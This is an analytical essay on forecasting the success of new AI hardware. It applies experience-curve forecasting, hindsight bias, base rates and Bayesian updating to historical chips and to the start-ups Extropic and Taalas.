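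Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Output had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case, so the two laws gave similar results. A rule based only on each year's output was worse at short-term forecasts. Another, which combined time with cumulative output, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it. In the test, Wright's law had the advantage of using actual later output, which a real forecaster would not know.

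Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Using solar-power costs up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of five or more (0.4 to 11 cents).

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the errors themselves. They collected costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly improving. Their forecasts started from the latest cost and extended the average yearly change, so an unusually good or bad year shifted every later forecast. With only six years of data behind each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error is

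(yearly noise)² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

Here h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. Costs and errors are in logarithms, and the yearly noise is how much the changes vary from year to year. The h inside the last bracket represents random ups and downs that accumulate over time. The h²/m term represents the error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

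The table applies the formula to a product whose cost has the same yearly noise as the price of a transistor, 0.24. An entry of 2.9 means the actual cost would typically differ from the forecast by a factor of 2.9 in either direction.

| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 37 (the full transistor record) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

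The real squared errors were about twice what this version predicts, mainly because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added this clustering to their model, which then matched the errors well. For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, there was also some evidence that progress was slower than predicted.

Even with 37 yearly changes on record, a five-year forecast can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.8, so a predicted 1.4-fold lead is weak evidence of whether the start-up's chip will be ahead. A predicted fivefold lead would be much more reliable.

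Using both laws doesn't help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' errors and found that when one was too optimistic, the other usually was too, and by a similar amount. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) still consider the two laws the best statistical methods available, and they consider it an open question which one to use.

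### Why a new device starts behind

Under Wright's law, a chip's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. A newcomer can double its output easily at first, since going from 1,000 units to 2,000 takes only 1,000 sales, but it starts from a high cost. Suppose an incumbent has made a million chips and a newcomer has made 1,000. If their first units cost the same and each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, the newcomer's chip now costs about nine times as much. If the incumbent doubles its cumulative output every year, the newcomer's must grow eightfold every year to catch up in five years. The newcomer would have to make about 32 million chips and find buyers for the early ones at several times the incumbent's price.

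A newcomer can avoid much of this by using a factory that already makes something else in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. Other products, such as phone and computer processors, used most of the rest and helped pay for improvements to the factories. A new digital design made in such a factory benefits from that experience immediately. Buyers outside AI can also help pay for a chip's improvement, as gamers did for Nvidia. A design that suits standard factories also benefits from Moore's law, because it can move to each new manufacturing process as it becomes available.

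HP's memristor had neither advantage, because it needed new materials and a process that nobody had yet made reliable. But being made in a standard factory doesn't guarantee success. Ordinary chip factories made TrueNorth and Graphcore's processors, and neither found many buyers.

The same four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip) and of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the chip. A newcomer that needs these parts benefits from its rivals' experience with them but has to compete with those rivals for supply.

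New devices also lack the history that a forecast needs. Farmer and Lafond's formula requires at least five yearly prices, and a new device usually has none on the day it is announced. Using the average for other technologies instead would be too optimistic, because the records come from survivors. Nagy and colleagues included only products with at least ten years of cost and output data, and Farmer and Lafond also removed those whose costs were not clearly falling. A device that never reached the market could not appear in either study. The success of simple trends is therefore a reason to trust forecasts only for the incumbent.

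### Has slower transistor scaling helped rivals?

There is a good argument that rivals should now find it easier to overtake incumbents. For decades, makers improved chips by shrinking transistors, but this has become harder and more expensive. If incumbents improve more slowly as a result, a rival's lead should last longer.

This happened to CPUs, whose performance per dollar rose about 48 percent a year at the height of Moore's law but only about 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. If a new chip with a tenfold lead were delayed five years, its lead would shrink to 1.4 times at the faster rate but only to 6.8 times at the slower one. The neurochips of the 1990s competed with CPUs that were improving at close to the faster rate, while GPUs began to replace CPUs in AI when CPUs were improving at the slower rate.

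Transistor costs have continued to level off. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that a transistor made on a nominal 7-nanometre process costs 0.62 times as much as one made on a 12-nanometre process, falling to 0.52 at 5 nanometres and 0.50 at 3. The last step may have saved more, since the article's own wafer prices and transistor areas imply about 0.37 at 3 nanometres. Wafers are still getting more expensive. A 3-nanometre wafer sells for around $25,000 to $27,000 and a 2-nanometre wafer for roughly $30,000, according to the market research firm TrendForce. In 2014, a 28-nanometre wafer cost about $3,000, according to TechSpot.

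*Defying Moore* also estimates that moving an AI chip from 12 to 3 nanometres would make it at most 2.9 times as fast on typical work, because smaller transistors don't speed up the parts of a program that wait for memory. In simulations, a specialised 12-nanometre design beat Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use 7- and 5-nanometre processes. If a real chip achieved that result, it would be strong evidence that rivals have more room to compete.

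Improvement in Nvidia's chips, however, has not slowed as the argument predicts. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. Over that period, cost-effectiveness rose by about 46 percent a year before the start of 2023 and about 47 percent a year after.

The gains came mostly from better design. Nvidia's conference talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) breaks down a thousandfold rise in peak inference speed per chip over ten years. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of about 16, instructions that do many multiplications at once a factor of 12.5, and skipping zeros a factor of 2. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* attributes only a factor of 2.5, or about 10 percent a year, to the move from 28- to 5-nanometre manufacturing.

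Nvidia can't repeat some of those gains indefinitely. Its chips have gone from 32 bits per number to 4, which leaves only two more halvings before they reach a single bit. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that mixing number formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Holding precision at 16 bits, they found that speed doubled every 1.43 years, while launch prices doubled about every five. This implies that speed per dollar rose about 41 percent a year. Progress was fast even without shorter numbers, although it included one-time gains from the new instructions.

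### Memory and margins

Memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 3.3 years. Because prices also rose, bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 7 percent a year. At that rate, a rival with ten times the bandwidth per dollar would still have a sevenfold lead after five years, whereas a tenfold lead in arithmetic would shrink to 1.8 times. This fits the history of Cerebras, which still had a large advantage in memory speed when demand for fast inference arrived five years after the company's first announcement.

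That opening may be narrowing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown much faster than its peak computing power. A rival counting on GPUs to remain poor at inference should not assume the 7 percent rate still holds.

Memory also limits how much a cheaper way of doing arithmetic can save. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while the share of the logic chips, which do the arithmetic, stayed near 13 percent. The rise is likely but not certain, because the widest error ranges overlap. If a rival chip's arithmetic circuits cost nothing but it needed the same memory and packaging, its components would still cost about 87 percent as much. Baumgärtner and Farmer describe a similar limit for wind power, where turbines became about 4 percent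 cheaper each year but the other costs of building a wind farm did not fall. A new kind of processor can avoid this limit if it does more work with the same memory or needs less of it.

Google and Amazon were able to compete with Nvidia, but Nvidia's profit margin explains this better than slower transistor scaling does. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, with Google's chip priced at cost and Nvidia's at its selling price. If the GB300 has the same 80 percent margin as the B200, it costs a fifth of its price to make, and it would be about twice as cost-effective as the TPU with both chips priced at cost. AMD and Intel, which also sell their chips at a profit, have had less success. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's and Intel's best GPUs had narrowed the performance gap with Nvidia's, but not by enough to cause a major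 shift in the market.

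## Could a forecaster have told the winners apart on the day?

Nobody knew in 2006 that GPUs would run most of the world's AI, or in 2014 that TrueNorth would run almost none of it. The six candidate signals are useful only if they would have distinguished such cases at the time. Testing this takes care, because anyone who scores the cases now knows how they turned out.

### Judging old announcements fairly

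People who know how an event turned out tend to think they would have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes an early test. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas that began in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group was not told the outcome. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one, so three of those groups got a false ending.

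Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British won gave it 57 percent. Students told that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among those who weren't told. In all 24 comparisons across the events, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 11 percentage points, which roughly doubled its odds. Being told the outcome also changed which facts students considered important. Those told of a British victory gave much more weight to a line about British officers learning caution.

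Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but this helped little, and the average effect was still 9 points. Later results are mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists a successful replication from 2021 with 890 people and two smaller failed ones from 2024 and 2025. If the original estimate is about right, someone who now feels that GPUs had a 20 percent chance in 2006, or odds of 1 to 4, should halve those odds to 1 to 8, or 11 percent.

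Famous cases are also a poor sample. Two of the six hardware families in this history became consequential, but that does not mean new AI hardware succeeds a third of the time. People remember GPUs because they succeeded and the memristor because HP promised so much, but few remember KnuEdge, which announced an AI chip and closed in 2018, or TeraDeep, which closed around 2016. Reuther and colleagues list both companies in their 2020 survey of AI chips.

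People judging in hindsight can also mistakenly use facts from after the announcement. Anthropic's orders made Trainium a success, but Anthropic did not exist when Amazon announced the chip in December 2020. Writing a date beside each piece of evidence prevents most such mistakes.

### How often does new AI hardware succeed?

A forecaster needs a base rate, the share of comparable past announcements that became consequential. The 2020 survey is a good source for one because it covers obscure chips as well as famous ones. The count below includes each maker once, leaves out research chips such as TrueNorth, and treats Habana as part of Intel, which owned it. Counted this way, the survey gives speed and power figures for 40 makers.

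Five years later, in summer 2025, Reuther and colleagues still listed AI chips from 30 of the 40. That 75 percent is only a rough survival rate. The list includes Graphcore, which had been acquired a year earlier, and a Toshiba processor from 2015. Some makers that dropped off the list had also not failed. AImotive licenses a design instead of selling a chip, and Cornami moved into encryption. The status of all 40 in late 2026 is uncertain. Groq, for instance, has since licensed its technology to Nvidia, and its founder has left.

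Surviving is much easier for an AI hardware maker than becoming important. Nvidia and Google were already established in 2020. Of the other makers, AMD, Amazon and Huawei each had 3 to 5 percent of the AI computing power sold in late 2025.

| Group in the 2020 survey | Number | Consequential by late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All makers with figures, except Nvidia and Google | 38 | 3 | 8 percent |
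| Makers of data-centre chips, except the same two | 17 | 3 | 18 percent |
| Neuromorphic and optical projects without figures | 14 | 0 | 0 percent |

Cambricon, which Epoch AI now tracks, might count as a fourth success. The count is also generous because it credits a maker for later chips. Amazon's entry in 2020 was Inferentia, a chip for inference, but Amazon became important because of a later chip, Trainium. AMD, Amazon and Huawei were all large companies building conventional digital chips, so their success is weak evidence about the chances of a start-up with a new kind of device.

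The last row is the closest match for such a start-up. No successes in 14 attempts does not prove that success is impossible. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimated rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2) = 1 ÷ 16 ≈ 6 percent

Adding a dozen of the neurochips from around 1990, none of which lasted, lowers the estimate to 1 in 28, or about 4 percent. So 5 percent is a reasonable base rate for a new kind of AI hardware, but it is very uncertain. Even if the true rate were 19 percent, 14 attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. Some of the 14 projects may also succeed later.

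### How accurate are technology forecasts?

Studies of past forecasts give very different success rates, mainly because they define success differently. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked clearly affected accuracy. It counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. By that rule, HP's hope in August 2010 of selling memristor products within three years would have counted as a success if they had appeared by about July 2014.

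By that rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Trilogy, HP and Intel's Nervana division, however, all promised products by dates that were too early, so a maker's own date deserves less trust than an independent forecaster's.

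Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable result. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and asked ten senior army scientists to score each from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for sensing, communication and computing, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel reviewed 100 forecasts from 1967 and judged fewer than half of them good and timely. Forecasts about computers and communications again did best, with about 80 percent judged good and timely.

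These high scores are less encouraging for a forecaster of AI chips than they look. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if a technology had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world. By that standard, a 2008 forecast that somebody would sell resistive memory by 2020 would have been correct, since Panasonic did so in 2013. Predicting that a device will take a large share of a market is much harder. One suggested reason for the good record on computers is that their falling costs were already visible in 1967. But a forecaster could tell from that trend only that computing would get cheaper, not which device would make it cheaper.

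Kott and Perconti also point out that they counted only forecasts somebody had made. They could not score important technologies that every forecaster missed, and this gap matters for GPUs.

### Scoring the cases

The table scores each case as of its announcement date and again three years later. A question mark means the public evidence was inconclusive.

| Hardware | Runs existing programs | Tested on buyers' work | Established factory or other market | User depends on it | Lead can outlast delay | Maker keeps to schedule |
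|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical computer, 1990 → 1993 | No → No | No → No | No → No | No → No | No → No | ? → ? |
| GPU computing, 2006 → 2009 | No → Partly | Partly → Yes | Yes → Yes | No → No | ? → Yes | Yes → Yes |
| Memristor, 2008 → 2011 | No → No | No → No | No → Partly | No → No | ? → ? | ? → ? |
| TrueNorth, 2014 → 2017 | No → Partly | No → Partly | Yes → Yes | No → Partly | ? → ? | ? → ? |
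| TPU, 2016 → 2019 | Yes → Yes | No → Yes | Yes → Yes | Yes → Yes | ? → Yes | ? → Yes |
| Wafer-scale engine, 2019 → 2022 | Partly → Partly | No → Partly | Yes → Yes | No → Partly | ? → ? | ? → Yes |

The two eventual winners, the TPU and GPUs, were only slightly ahead on the day they were announced. The TPU had three clear signals and GPUs had two, while TrueNorth and the wafer-scale engine had one each, and the optical computer and memristor had none. Three years later, the TPU had all six and GPUs had four, compared with two for the wafer-scale engine and one for TrueNorth.

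Convincing tests on buyers' work came late, but both winners had one within three years. Forecasters could see from the start that both winners had a suitable factory, but so did two of the other four, so this signal was better for ruling hardware out than for picking winners. Only the TPU already had a user that depended on it when it was announced.

Several marks are debatable, and anyone filling in the table today has the same problem as Fischhoff's students. GPUs score a yes for schedule because Nvidia had been selling graphics cards for years and the first card for CUDA was already in shops. But CUDA itself was unfinished, so a stricter scorer would put a question mark there, and GPUs would tie with TrueNorth and the wafer-scale engine. The test is also circular, because the signals were drawn from these same cases.

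### Turning signals into a probability

Counting signals treats them all as equally important. A better method starts from the base rate and updates it with Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × strength of each signal

A signal's strength is the share of winners that have it divided by the share of other hardware that has it. For example, if 80 percent of winners and 20 percent of other hardware have a signal, its strength is 4.

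A base rate of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. A chip with both signals has odds of 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 to 19, or a probability of 12 ÷ 31 = 39 percent. The chip is still more likely to fail because the base rate is so low.

Multiplying both strengths is correct only if the signals are independent, meaning that having one does not make the other more likely among winners or among losers. The TPU's signals were not independent, because a chip Google depended on had to run Google's programs. When signals overlap, the second adds less. If its strength falls from 3 to 1.5 once the forecaster knows about the first, the odds are 6 to 19, or a 24 percent chance. If it adds nothing, the odds are 4 to 19, or 17 percent.

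A missing signal is also evidence. In the example, 20 percent of winners and 80 percent of non-winners lack the first signal. Its absence therefore multiplies the odds of winning by 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25, which cuts the probability from 5 percent to about 1 percent.

The signal strengths of 4 and 3 are only illustrations, because six hardware families are too few to establish the real ones. For example, on the announcement date, one of the two winners had a user that depended on it, and none of the four others did. Those raw shares, 1 in 2 and 0 in 4, would make the signal infinitely strong. Laplace's rule changes them to 2 in 4 and 1 in 6, for a strength of 3. If one of the four others had also had such a user, the strength would have been 1.5. At a 5 percent success rate, a sample with 20 winners would need about 400 announcements.

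Rough strengths still help show what the method would have produced. The same calculation gives a strength of 1.5 for having an established factory or other market, 0.5 for lacking one, and 0.6 for lacking a dependent user.

| Hardware on its announcement date | Calculation | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| TPU | 1 × 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to 19 | 19 percent |
| GPUs, TrueNorth and wafer-scale engine | 1 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 to 19 | 5 percent |
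| Optical computer and memristor | 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to 19 | 2 percent |

These estimates leave out the other four signals, which either had too many unknowns or overlapped with these two. The method would have picked out the TPU, but it would have given GPUs the same chance as two chips that did not become consequential. The strengths of the two signals come from the same cases being scored, so the method would probably do worse on new ones.

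### GPUs in 2006 and wafers in 2019

Nvidia's record of shipping products might have raised the GPU estimate, perhaps to 10 percent. That is low for the hardware that came to dominate AI, but it could still have been reasonable, since one in ten such forecasts should come true. The method's more basic fault is that a forecaster who went through a list of AI hardware announcements in 2006 would not have considered GPUs, because Nvidia's announcement never mentioned AI.

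A forecaster can do better by watching what researchers use as well as what makers announce. Steinkraus and colleagues had trained a neural network on graphics cards the year before, and by late 2009 researchers had also run a good test on large networks. Both winners had such a test within three years and none of the others clearly did, so Laplace's rule makes a test like this about 4.5 times as likely for a winner as for the others. That raises the estimate for GPUs from 5 percent to about 18 percent. The remaining doubt was about demand, which no test of the chip could settle.

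Giving the wafer-scale engine a 5 percent chance in 2019 of becoming consequential looks sensible, since the chip is still niche. But the method estimates only that chance, so it treats Cerebras, with $26.1 billion of contracted work, much like TrueNorth. An investor would have wanted a separate forecast of whether the chip would find a profitable niche.

A forecaster also needed a separate estimate for each job, because a test in August 2024 was good evidence about inference but almost none about training. Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, got 1,833 tokens a second from the company's public chatbot using a model with 8 billion weights, slightly more than the advertised 1,800. For a model with 70 billion weights, Cerebras advertised 450 tokens a second. Two months later, Artificial Analysis measured 2,100 on a model of that size running on the same chip. A forecaster should therefore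 repeat a test before treating an early result as the hardware's limit.

### Extropic's random bits

Extropic, an American start-up, makes chips that produce random numbers with controlled odds. It announced its first hardware, a test chip called X0 and a desktop machine for experiments, in *Inside X0 and XTR-0* on 29 October 2025.

The basic circuit is a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which uses the electrical noise in ordinary transistors to switch at random between +1 and −1. Each p-bit multiplies its neighbours' states by weights and adds the results. If the sum is x, the p-bit's average state is tanh(x), which flattens out at +1 and −1. If the sum is 0.5, the average is 0.46, so the p-bit is at +1 about 73 percent of the time.

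Each reading is either +1 or −1, so the chip has to average many readings to estimate the 0.46. With 32 independent readings the typical error is 0.16, and with 128 it is 0.08. Each extra bit of precision needs four times as many readings. This is not a drawback when the user wants random samples, as in some physics simulations and searches for good solutions to a puzzle.

Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) argues that such chips suit generative AI because generating is sampling. A chatbot does sample in its last step, when it picks the next token at random according to a list of probabilities. But nearly all the computing goes into calculating those probabilities, mostly by matrix multiplication.

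The company's next chip, Z1, has 269,568 p-bits, each with connections to 16 others, and should use less than 1 watt. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), the design has gone to the factory, and customers can get early access in 2027. The company claims up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs "for the right workloads". On 30 July, Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding $75 million letter of intent from the US Commerce Department. The company must meet milestones to get the money.

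Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) is more relevant to mainstream AI because it applies Z1 to a small language model, with a conventional programmable chip doing the steps that Z1 can't. The company estimates that this setup would use 0.29 microjoules per token, compared with 41 for an H100 running at a tenth of its peak, a 139-fold reduction. At the H100's full peak, the reduction would be 14-fold. These estimates are based on the X0 test chip because Z1 has not run the model.

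The estimate also leaves out the readout, the final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. With the readout on the programmable chip, Extropic's own figure rises to about 136 microjoules. The H100 also needs a readout, which has about 26 million weights (512 for each of about 50,000 tokens), more than twice as many as the rest of the model. Including it brings the H100 to about 132 microjoules on Extropic's assumptions, and the saving disappears. If a GPU did the readout and Z1 did the rest, the saving would be about 30 percent.

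A larger model would spend a smaller share of its energy on the readout, so it could save more. The comparison also assumes an H100 that performs unusually many operations per joule, which makes Z1 look relatively less efficient. But a model with 70 billion weights would need more than 130,000 Z1 chips, because each chip has about 2.1 million connections and uses four for each weight. Extropic also estimates that its design needs about ten times as much training computation to match the quality of GPT-2, a 2019 model. That estimate extends a trend almost 50-fold beyond Extropic's largest training run.

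Outside research supports the idea of p-bits more than it supports Extropic's chip. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Camsari, 2026) describes a machine built by connecting ordinary reprogrammable chips, with nearly four times as many p-bits as Z1. It matched a GPU's accuracy on physics problems when the chips exchanged data often enough. Buyers may therefore be able to get p-bits from hardware already on sale, and Extropic has to beat that hardware as well as GPUs.

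Extropic says that standard factories can make its chips, but it has not named a user that depends on them. The method therefore leaves its chance at about 5 percent. This estimate would change most if someone outside Extropic measured a complete language model on Z1, including the readout and all data transfers, and compared it with a busy GPU running a model of equal quality. A large saving would raise the estimate to about 18 percent, while no saving would lower it to between 1 and 2 percent.

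### Taalas's fixed model

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has done the opposite and removed almost all flexibility. Its HC1 chip, announced in February 2026, has the 8 billion weights of one small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. The chip never has to fetch those weights from memory, so it avoids the bandwidth limit. Users can add a small set of adjustable weights to adapt the model to a task, but a different model needs a different chip.

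CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) repeats Taalas's claims that the chip is about ten times as fast as Cerebras', uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives the chip's speed for one user as about 17,000 tokens a second, against 2,000 for Cerebras and 600 for Groq. Its writer worked for Taalas as a contractor, so this is not independent confirmation, but anyone can try the chip through a public chatbot. He concedes that Taalas compressed the weights to between 3 and 6 bits, which clearly made the answers worse.

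The HC1's speed advantage over GPUs depends heavily on precision. *失业小哥7000行代码，复刻了AMD重金收购的AI芯片！* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, repeats a claim that the HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. That implies about 230 tokens a second for the H200, which is plausible if it runs the model at 16 bits, where its memory bandwidth allows 300. At 4 bits, close to the HC1's precision, the limit would be 1,200, and the HC1 would be at least 14 times as fast. That is still a large lead, but only in speed for one user. An H100 working at a seventh of its 8-bit peak could match the HC1's 17,000 tokens a second in total across many users.

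heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator, and its main weakness is age. Willison was already using the same model on Cerebras' service in August 2024, 18 months before Taalas announced its chip. Taalas reportedly needs as little as two months to produce a chip for a new model. If so, customers could replace their chips as models improve, but they would have to buy new ones each time. A bank that has approved one model for sorting documents might accept that. A company selling the best available chatbot probably would not.

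AMD announced on 6 August 2026 that it would buy Taalas. *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026) describes the purchase as a way around the limits of memory bandwidth and power. According to *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), AMD did not disclose the price and expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter, if regulators approved. The deal would give Taalas money and access to AMD's customers, but it is weak evidence of demand. Intel, for example, bought Nervana in 2016 and abandoned its training chip less than four years later.

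Taalas scores similarly to Extropic on factory and users, but it has a working chip whose speed outsiders can measure. A thorough independent test would have a strength of about 4.5. Taalas' public demonstration uses an outdated model, so it deserves perhaps 2, which puts the company's chance at about 9 percent. The most informative evidence would be a named customer that runs a paid service on these chips and orders a second set when its first model goes out of date. That would show that the customer depends on the hardware and will pay to replace it, and would raise the estimate to roughly 30 percent. If AMD is still showing demonstrations in 2028 without such a customer, the estimate should fall well below 5 percent.
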